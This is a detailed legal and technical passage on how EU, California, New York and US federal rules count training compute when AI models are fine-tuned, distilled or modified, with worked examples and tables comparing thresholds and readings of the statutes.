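| Operations counted | Compute | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 3.6 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Training and generation of the kept tokens | 4.9 × 10^24 | 13% |
| Training and generation of all tokens | 1.6 × 10^25 | 42% |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the systemic-risk threshold, so if the modifier keeps the data private, the annex requires the 42 percent figure and the modifier becomes a provider. If the modifier publishes all the data, the figure is 10 percent and the modifier does not become a provider.

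For smaller models, the result can depend on how the Commission interprets the direct count. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train originally. Suppose a modifier gives it a very large reinforcement learning run, training on 1 trillion tokens and processing 24 tokens during generation for each of them, the ratio in the *Divergent Paths* runs. Training alone would use 7 percent of the original compute, and training plus generation would use 60 percent. The modifier would have no duties under a literal reading of "directly contributing" but would be a provider under Erben and colleagues' reading.

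### Three modifications of 20 percent

Suppose the first model in a chain took 100 units of compute, and three companies each add 20 units to the version they receive. Because the guidelines leave open which model is the original, the third company could calculate its share in several ways:

| Counted as the modification | Counted as the original | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Its own 20 units | First model, 100 units | 20% |
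| Its own 20 units | Model it received, 140 units | 14% |
| All three modifications, 60 units | First model, 100 units | 60% |

The third company becomes a provider only under the 60 percent reading, which would already have made the second company a provider at 40 percent. The guidelines' wording does not support that reading well, because it refers to the compute used for "the modification", and the third company used only 20 units. The annex's rule on reused weights supports using 140 units as the original model's compute, since the compute behind the received weights is part of that model's cumulative total.

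On that reading, the test becomes more lenient with each modification. After ten modifications of 20 units each, the model's total compute is 300 units, so the next company could add almost 100 more, nearly as much as the original training used, and stay below one third.

The rule on reused weights adds the steps together, but only to calculate a model's cumulative total for the 10^25 threshold. When several providers train a model, Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the Commission once the original and later training together are reasonably certain to exceed that threshold, but they do not specify which company should notify it.

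The case for adding the three modifications together is stronger if a single company makes them all. Its final version differs from the model it received by 60 units of training. If each modification were counted separately, the company could avoid a provider's duties by releasing an intermediate version every 20 units. The guidelines do not mention this situation.

If no later company in the chain becomes a provider, then under Orrick's reading the first provider is responsible for a version that has had 60 percent more training and that it may never have seen. Orrick also warns that failing to update the documentation would undermine the Act's transparency aims, since fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks.

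### The 30 percent margin

Providers may estimate compute by any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If a provider reports 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the actual amount can be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Nothing in the guidelines allows a provider to use the margin to round down, for example by reporting 9 × 10^24 when its best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25.

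The one-third rule depends on two estimates, and their errors can compound. Suppose a modifier's estimates give a share of exactly one third. If the original figure is exact and the modifier's figure is within 30 percent, the true share lies between 23 and 43 percent. If both figures can be wrong by 30 percent, the true share lies between 18 and 62 percent. The errors partly cancel if the modifier uses the same formula for both figures and the formula is wrong in the same direction each time.

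The choice of method can matter as much as the margin. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database, one in each pair based on parameters and tokens and the other on hardware, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the hardware estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other is 8.6 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission requires only one estimate, so a provider that in good faith considers the lower one more accurate can stay below the threshold.

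Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about how a company trains its models. But it counts everything the chips do, including evaluations and repeated work that the annex excludes. It also requires the chip's peak speed at the precision used in training. Chips typically perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision. A modifier who trains in 8-bit but enters the 16-bit speed could therefore report about half the true amount.

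### Why the original figure is often missing

Providers do not have to share the original model's compute figure with downstream companies. Many open-weight models without systemic-risk status may have no official record of the figure, because the open-source exemption described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* frees their providers from preparing documentation for the authorities.

Developers rarely publish training compute voluntarily, as Erben and colleagues note, and those who do often omit how they estimated it. They may regard the model's architecture and the training dataset's size as trade secrets. Published figures can also be incomplete. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B covers only pretraining, and Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning added roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1 percent. The omitted share would be much larger for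 a model with extensive reinforcement learning.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* criticises the compute threshold partly because downstream companies may find it difficult to measure. The problem gets worse in a chain of modifications, since a company that stays below one third normally has no duty to record what it added. The next company may then have to fall back on the substitute thresholds.

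### Checking declared figures

Erben and colleagues describe several ways regulators could check a provider's figure. The easiest is to compare the hardware estimate with the one based on parameters and tokens. The Act also requires documentation of energy use, which regulators could use to estimate how long the chips ran. But honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible enough to be evidence of a breach. A provider that reported half its true compute would probably pass. A provider that falsified all its figures consistently would probably pass too, because the regulator relies on the provider for the data.

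Cloud companies have independent billing and performance monitoring records of how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. These records give an upper limit on the size of a training run. But a developer can split its work among several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation.

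Regulators could also look for models that perform better than expected for their declared compute, since such a model could have had more training than its provider declared. This check needs no confidential information, but it cannot distinguish hidden compute from better data or methods. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest using it to decide which models to investigate. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

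These checks are least useful for small runs. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 1 billion tokens would take 128 Nvidia H100 chips about 13 hours at the utilisation Meta reported. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could recognise a large training run by a customer's use of tens of thousands of connected chips, but runs that cross a legal threshold can use far fewer. If 1,000 H100s were used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, they would reach one third of the model's original training compute in about a week, and the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP in less than a day. A modifier who downloads the weights and owns the chips leaves no cloud records.

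A model's performance is also a poor guide to how much compute was used to modify it. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 45 to 68 percent, using only about 2 percent of the original training compute. A regulator who inferred compute from this score would suspect that the fine-tuning had used much more.

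Comparing total compute before and after a modification does not help either. A 30 percent error in the compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 4,000 times the compute of the 1-billion-token run. A modifier that believes its compute is below the one-third threshold, or falsely claims that it is, also files no figure with the Commission, so the Commission has nothing to compare with other records.

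## California and New York: from a fixed line for fine-tuning to a running total

A modifier in the European Union has to compare its own compute with the original model's, which the original developer may never have published. California's legislature began with the same kind of rule in a 2024 bill, then switched to a fixed threshold that a modifier could check from its own records. The governor vetoed the bill. California's 2025 law uses a running total instead, and New York has copied it almost word for word.

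### SB 1047's drafts

Senate Bill 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether those models could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Under the draft of 5 June 2024, a modified copy of a model was a "derivative model", exempt from most of the draft's requirements, unless someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original model's training compute. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, identified a loophole that let a developer copy its own model onto other hardware, change nothing and claim the exemption for the copy. The committee's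 amendments made developers responsible for both the original models and the derivatives, and replaced the 25 percent threshold with a fixed one of 3 × 10^25 operations. The final bill, which passed at the end of August, added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

The relative and fixed thresholds are equal when the original model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the original model used more compute than that, a modifier reaches the fixed threshold first.

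| Compute of original model | 25 percent of it | Fixed threshold | Fixed threshold as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 30% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 15% |
| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3% |

The committee had doubts about the new threshold even as it proposed it. The original developer would have to guarantee the safety of a model that others could fine-tune with almost a third as much compute as its original training, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It compared the size of GPT-4's training data, which leaked specifications suggested was 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Thirty percent of 13 trillion tokens is 3.9 trillion, about 20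 million times as many as 200,000. A change in behaviour after 100 examples may be only a change in tone, so the comparison doesn't show how little fine-tuning can make a safe model dangerous. The committee responded to its doubts by letting a state agency revise the threshold from 2027 as evidence came in.

### Covered models and their derivatives

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text, had two classes of model. Until 2027, a "covered model" was either of the following:

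- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million
- a model created by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million

A "covered model derivative" was any of these:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million
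- a copy combined with other software

The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a derivative by exposing it to additional data. Merging involves no additional data, so a merged copy would presumably have been a derivative no matter how much compute was used to train the weights merged into it. The definition also excluded changes to smaller models. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was not a covered model, so a company could have trained it further with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without triggering the fine-tuning rule.

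The cost tests used average market prices for cloud computing. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. That much computing costs more than $10 million if the chip's rental price is above 49 cents per hour. The 10^26 operations of a covered model cost more than $100 million only if the price is above $1.46 per hour. As computing became cheaper, the bill could therefore have stopped covering models that used the same amount of compute. From 2027, the agency could have changed the required number of operations, but not the dollar amounts.

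The cost test in the definition of a derivative is ambiguous, but no court had to interpret it because the bill was vetoed. On a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that means a run of at least 7.3 × 10^24 operations, so almost every real fine-tuned model would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. The phrase "the cost of which" could instead refer to the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, in which case copies fine-tuned in small runs would also count as derivatives. This second reading fits the committee's aim of making developers responsible for derivatives, and the earlier draft had no cost test at this point in the text.

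The class of a modified model determined who was responsible for it, and the original developer remained responsible for derivatives. That developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its tests had to cover the risks of later modifications. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. However, it had to be able to shut down, and protect from theft, only the copies it controlled.

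A modifier who passed both the compute and the cost threshold became a "developer" and took on all of these duties for the new model. The committee wrote that responsibility "switches over to the party that fine-tuned the model". The final text applied this rule to fine-tuning a derivative as well as an original model, so a later company in a chain could also become the developer. It did not specify whether several smaller fine-tuning runs counted together toward the thresholds.

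### The open-weight objection and the veto

A developer that publishes its weights can't control what other people train the model to do. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing that developers could be liable for downstream uses they could neither foresee nor block, and that this would make it harder to release weights. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. It also objected to requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models.

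The committee replied in its analysis that the bill's duties applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train and largely matched what leading developers already claimed to do. It rewrote the shutdown rule so developers could comply through the hardware they controlled, and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". Wiener and the bill's sponsors also wanted an exemption for harmful information that people could easily find elsewhere, and the final text included one.

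The reply settles the dispute about shutdown but not the one about liability. An open-weight developer would still have had to anticipate what others could do with trillions of tokens of further training. The final text softened the June version's standard of "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and it excluded harms that the developer's release did not cause or materially enable. A court might have found that a company had taken reasonable care even though someone later made its model dangerous. But the company would have had to judge whether its care was reasonable before releasing the weights, since it couldn't recall them.

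Newsom objected to using size as the test. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security" and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether someone uses a model in a high-risk setting, and for applying strict standards to basic functions whenever a large system performed them.

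The argument about smaller models is particularly relevant to fine-tuning, which is how many developers make specialised models. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold applied only to models already above 10^26 operations. The agency could have lowered the compute thresholds, but that would not have fully answered Newsom's point, because only the legislature could have changed the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train.

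### SB 53's running total

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group of experts to advise on regulating advanced models. In its June 2025 report, the group warned against relying on one threshold metric and recommended that lawmakers make it possible to replace the metrics as well as update the numbers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It still selects models by compute alone but requires much less of their developers, who mainly have to publish information and report serious incidents.

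The law covers "frontier models". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI legislation, defines these as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law has no cost test and no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

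Under a counting clause, the total has to include the operations used in the first training run as well as those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any other significant change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model is a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

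The law's duties fall on two groups:

- A **frontier developer** is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition adds a condition: the person "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" for it as the frontier model threshold requires.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

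The counting clause is much shorter than the European Commission's annex and does not mention synthetic data, discarded experiments or merged models. Because it uses the word "include", the clause could cover operations it does not list, so it is unclear whether a developer that generates large amounts of training text must count the compute used to do so.

### A small modification of a very large model

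Suppose a firm takes another company's model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it with 10^20 operations. The fine-tuning uses one two-millionth of the original compute, and eight H100 chips could finish it in about nine hours. SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for the result, at least if small runs counted as creating derivatives. SB 53 has no rule on derivatives, and its text can be read in two ways.

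**All the compute behind the model counts.** On this reading, the firm has made a frontier model and is its developer. The total includes the original training run, whoever carried it out, because the words "the developer applies" limit only the later modifications and a "preceding foundation model" can belong to anyone. The modified model's total is therefore just over 2 × 10^26 operations, and the firm has trained it, since fine-tuning is a form of training. The condition in the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, so the compute the firm "has used" should include the original run too.

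A reader made this argument in a comment under *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the bill's final weeks in the legislature. The reader quoted the counting clause and asked why the original training run should not count for someone who fine-tunes a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also describes the count as cumulative, covering initial training and any fine-tuning or modifications. This description supports classifying the modified model as a frontier model, but it doesn't settle whether one developer's total includes both companies' compute.

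**Only the firm's own compute counts.** On the other reading, "has used" has its ordinary meaning. The firm used 10^20 operations and the original developer used 2 × 10^26, so only the original developer is a frontier developer. *More on SB 53* reads the definition this way, stressing that the compute must be the person's own. The post concludes that companies have no duties when they fine-tune other companies' models, and it predicts that most large companies will work this way.

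An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the definition in similar terms in September 2025, two weeks before the bill became law. It describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and has "access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". A firm with only enough compute for 10^20 operations would not fit that description, because the threshold is a million times higher. The analysis is evidence of what legislators intended, but it isn't part of the law, and the quoted sentence is a summary that doesn't discuss fine-tuning someone else's model.

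The law's stated purpose also supports counting only a developer's own compute. The legislature wanted to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether "frontier developer" still applies to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". If the original training run counted, anyone who trained a 2 × 10^26-operation model for even a few more minutes would be a frontier developer.

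Each side can explain the words that seem to favour the other. If all compute counts, the condition about what the person "has used" may still have a purpose, even though the definition already requires a frontier model. It could address unfinished training, since someone who has started a run may not have reached 10^26 operations yet. If only the firm's own compute counts, the counting clause still matters because it stops a developer from counting its pretraining and later reinforcement learning separately.

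*More on SB 53* also quotes the definition with "foundation model" where the enacted text has "frontier model". In the quoted version, the person's own compute is the only measure of size, so the post's reading looks more certain than it does under the enacted text.

The own-compute reading is still the better one for deciding who has duties, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the person's compute and the counting clause describes the model's. The modified model can then be a frontier model although the firm that modified it is not a frontier developer. The two readings give these results:

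| Case | All compute counts | Only own compute counts |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 and adds 3 × 10^25 itself | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| A firm adds 3 × 10^25 to another company's model of 8 × 10^25 | Frontier developer | No duties |
| A firm adds 10^20 to another company's model of 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | No duties |
| A firm adds 1.1 × 10^26 to another company's model of 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
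| A firm adds 10^20 to Llama 3.1 405B | No duties | No duties |

In the second case, under the own-compute reading, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations has no frontier developer, because neither company used more than 10^26. Companies could exploit this by dividing the training between them. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies but has no such rule for compute. A court might treat two subsidiaries that planned the training together as one developer, but the law's definitions do not require it to.

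Whichever reading applies, a firm that specialises a model heavily can also argue that the result is no longer a foundation model and so can't be a frontier model. A model that can only classify insurance claims, for example, may no longer be "designed for generality of output", as a foundation model must be.

The original developer's duties are also uncertain. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. *More on SB 53* warns that this could make the original developer report on changes by an unrelated company, even if the weights are public and the modifier is anonymous. The enacted provision does not contain the one-sentence exception that the post proposed. The risk seems small, however, because the duty applies when a developer deploys a model, and the original developer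 does not deploy a version that someone else made and released.

The California Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It can recommend clearer wording, but only the legislature can adopt it. The department's page about the review repeats the counting clause. In July, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) put a nearly identical clause into a federal bill.

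### What the revenue test leaves

The $500 million test determines how much a frontier developer must do, not whether its model counts as a frontier model. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a model, giving the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and the developer's website and contact details. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

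Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency reports, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These duties replaced SB 1047's testing requirements. They don't apply to a company with revenue of $500 million or less, however capable its models are.

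Such a company could exist, because at $2 per chip-hour and the speed Meta reported, 10^26 operations cost about $137 million, which a start-up could pay with investors' money while its revenue was still small. *More on SB 53* points out that a model is not safer just because a start-up trained it. The legislature partly conceded this in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue limit at $100 million. A developer can also lose the exemption without training anything new. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027.

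The revenue does not have to come from AI. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Few of them are likely to train a model with 10^26 operations, but many could fine-tune one, so the dispute about whose compute counts matters much more to them than to a small firm. If the original training run counts, one of these banks that adds 10^20 operations to a 2 × 10^26 model needs a full framework for catastrophic risk, while a start-up that does the same needs only the short report when it deploys the model. If only the firm's own compute counts, neither has any duties.

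### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she criticised the bill for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

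The first version measured size differently, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if, according to a summary on Mondaq, their compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the main threshold. The rule would have covered small models that had acquired much of a frontier model's ability with little training of their own.

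Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the cost tests and the rule on distillation. New York's law now uses California's definition of a frontier model, with the same clause on counting compute. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also copies California's definitions of frontier developer and large frontier developer, including the $500 million revenue test.

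New York therefore treats a distilled model according to how its developer made it. A student trained from scratch on a frontier model's output has its own original training run, so the parent's compute doesn't count toward its total. The clause also doesn't mention the operations used to generate that output. If the student starts from open weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the student's total. If a developer removes part of a frontier model and uses distillation to restore its abilities, the result is a modification of that frontier model, whose original training counts in full.

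The definitions New York shares with California leave the same uncertainty about small modifications. Cooley treats the question as open, advising companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether the law applies to them. Unlike California, New York defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This could help close the gap for divided training, because two companies that agree to split a training run could count as one developer. A company that independently modifies someone else's model would not be part of such a group.

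New York can also clarify the count more easily, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the law, whereas California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations. The office could, for example, specify whose compute counts when a company fine-tunes a model it did not train. But it could not change the law's definitions, and a regulation that contradicted them could be challenged in court.

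The law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. A small firm that became a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's model would therefore have reporting duties but not face these penalties.

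New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the entry in the state's code, gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must also register by that date. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the attorney general, Letitia James, had set up a unit to enforce the law. A large frontier developer that does not file the required disclosure faces a penalty of $1,000 per day. A bank in New York that has fine-tuned a 2 × 10^26 model may have to file, depending on which reading of the compute definition is correct.

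## US federal rules: reporting by training run and the 25 percent lines in export control

California and New York add later training to the original run. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department instead proposed a reporting rule based on single training runs. In January 2025 it issued an export control that used a running total and had two separate 25 percent thresholds for modifications. The department never finalised the reporting rule and does not enforce the export control on models. The current federal framework selects models by their cyber capabilities instead of their training compute.

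### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

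The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward these thresholds. It referred to a model and the computing power used to train it, which fits adding up compute across training runs better than measuring each run separately. But it had no rule for a company that further trains someone else's model, so it was unclear whose compute counted.

This gap mattered especially for the biological threshold. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on 41 billion tokens of genetic data takes about 10^23 operations. If the fine-tuning counts alone, all of the data is biological, so the biological threshold applies and slightly more fine-tuning would exceed it. If the fine-tuning is added to the original training, biological data makes up less than 0.3 percent of the tokens, so the general threshold of 10^26 applies instead, and the model does not reach it.

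The order did account for modification in its definition of the models. The Federal Register notice of the proposed reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), repeats that definition. It includes models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, even if their developers have added safeguards. A model could qualify because of what someone else might do to it later. The definition doesn't limit how much compute an easy modification can use.

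### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. Its proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have required anyone in the United States to notify the department every quarter if they conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

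The proposal defines both "training" and "training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and lists pretraining and fine-tuning techniques as examples. So if one company pretrains a model and another fine-tunes it, the fine-tuning is a separate training run.

The definition is less clear when one company both pretrains and fine-tunes a model. Each stage is a process by which the model learns, so each could be a separate run. But the definition also equates a run with "training", which could mean the whole sequence. Counting the stages separately is the more natural reading because the duty applied to "any" run above 10^26. The table compares both readings with California's running total.

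| Case | Each stage is a run | One company's whole training is a run | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer pretrains with 8 × 10^25 and adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | No report | Report | Frontier developer |
| A developer pretrains in two stages of 6 × 10^25 | No report | Report | Frontier developer |
| A firm adds 10^20 to another company's model of 2 × 10^26 | No report | No report | Disputed |
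| A firm adds 1.1 × 10^26 to another company's model of 2 × 10^26 | Report | Report | Frontier developer |

Under a per-run count, developers could avoid reporting by dividing their training. A developer could stop pretraining at 6 × 10^25 operations, save the weights, and later resume from them for another 6 × 10^25. The proposal had no clause for counting the two stages together. It also did not specify how long a pause had to last, or what had to change, for resumed training to count as a new run.

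Counting compute per training run protected small modifiers. A firm that fine-tuned a very large model had to count only its own computing operations, so it didn't need the original developer's figure and couldn't inherit a reporting duty.

The 10^26 threshold determined which companies had to report, but those companies could also have had to disclose smaller runs. Once a company notified the department of a large run, the department would have asked about all the company's ongoing or planned work on dual-use foundation models, including safety test results. A developer that reported a run of 2 × 10^26 operations might therefore have had to describe its later fine-tuning.

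A note in the proposal also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the standard formula for training compute, even though chips often perform both in one step. If developers could have counted the pair as one operation, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would have counted as 8 × 10^25, below the threshold.

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the department had adopted a final rule. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that he did so within hours of taking office. The proposal relied on the order for its purpose and technical conditions, so the department had little reason to continue with it.

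### Control number 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before the change of president. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it restricted exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

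The new export control number 4E091 covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Sending them to any other country required a licence, but companies based in the United States and 18 listed countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, were exempt if they stored them securely. The department would normally refuse a licence to companies based elsewhere.

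Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm analysis, summarises 4E091 as covering any closed-weight model (one whose developer has not published its weights) above 10^26 operations. However, the notes to the official entry exempt some of these models, including many built from open-weight models.

The control used a running total of the operations in pretraining and "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning the pre-trained model", excluding the collection and curation of data. The entry also derived the standard formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, for a model with a single layer. Developers had to count the operations needed for every training step "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This probably means they could leave out calculations they repeated only to save memory, as under the European guidelines.

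The rule also avoided California's problem of whose compute counts, because it controlled the weights. If a firm used 10^20 operations to fine-tune a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, the resulting weights were still above the 10^26 threshold and needed a licence, regardless of which company had done each part of the training.

Working abroad did not exempt modifiers from the control either. The rule covered weights produced in other countries if the developer had trained them on certain US-controlled chips. A note extended this to foreign-produced models that had been fine-tuned or quantised. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits and may involve no training. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that further training on uncontrolled chips would not remove such a model from US jurisdiction.

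### Training data from another model

The European guidelines never add the compute used to train a parent model to its student's total. The Diffusion Rule did so in some cases. Its test had two steps:

1. If more than 10 percent of a model's operations involved training on unpublished data from a single other model, the operations used to generate that data counted.
2. If the weights of the other model were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too.

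Suppose a company has a closed model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it on unpublished text from another closed model, which was trained with 1.5 × 10^26. If the fine-tuning uses 10^21 operations, it is far below 10 percent of the total, and the company adds none of the other model's training compute. If it uses 5 × 10^24, it is about 11 percent, and the company must add all of that compute. Its total then rises from 4.5 × 10^25 to more than 1.9 × 10^26, and the modified model becomes subject to the control, although the company's own training is less than half the threshold.

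This rule could cover a small model that got much of its ability from a large one. But its result depended heavily on the 10 percent threshold, and the modifier might not know how much compute went into the other company's model. The rule treated different versions of a generating model as one model, so a company could not avoid the threshold by switching between fine-tuned copies. If several closed models each supplied enough data, only the one with the most training compute counted. Developers never had to count the same operation twice, even if two of the generating models were derived from the same earlier model.

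### The 25 percent line for models built on open weights

Published weights were exempt from 4E091, regardless of how much compute their developer had used. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also wanted users to be able to fine-tune these models for beneficial purposes, so it extended the exemption to closed models built from open weights with limited additional training.

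The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. California's June 2024 draft had used the same percentage, but of the original model's compute. The reference figure in 4E091 was instead the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model in the world, using the most efficient published methods. Writing M for this figure, the limit was

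L = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × M

All open-weight models therefore had the same limit at any given time. If M was 2 × 10^26, someone could add 5 × 10^25 operations to a small open-weight model or a large one. The two parts of the limit were equal when M was 10^26.

The limit was only one of several conditions. A closed model built from open weights needed a licence only if it met all of these:

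- The running total was at least 10^26.
- The additional training exceeded L.
- The running total was at least M, because the rule exempted every closed model trained with less than that.

The table shows how these conditions apply to a company that adds training to an open-weight model and keeps the result private, assuming that no data from other models has to be counted.

| M | Original | Added | Total | Controlled? |
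|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 | No, total below 10^26 |
| 8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No, added training below L |
| 8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No, added training below L and total below M |
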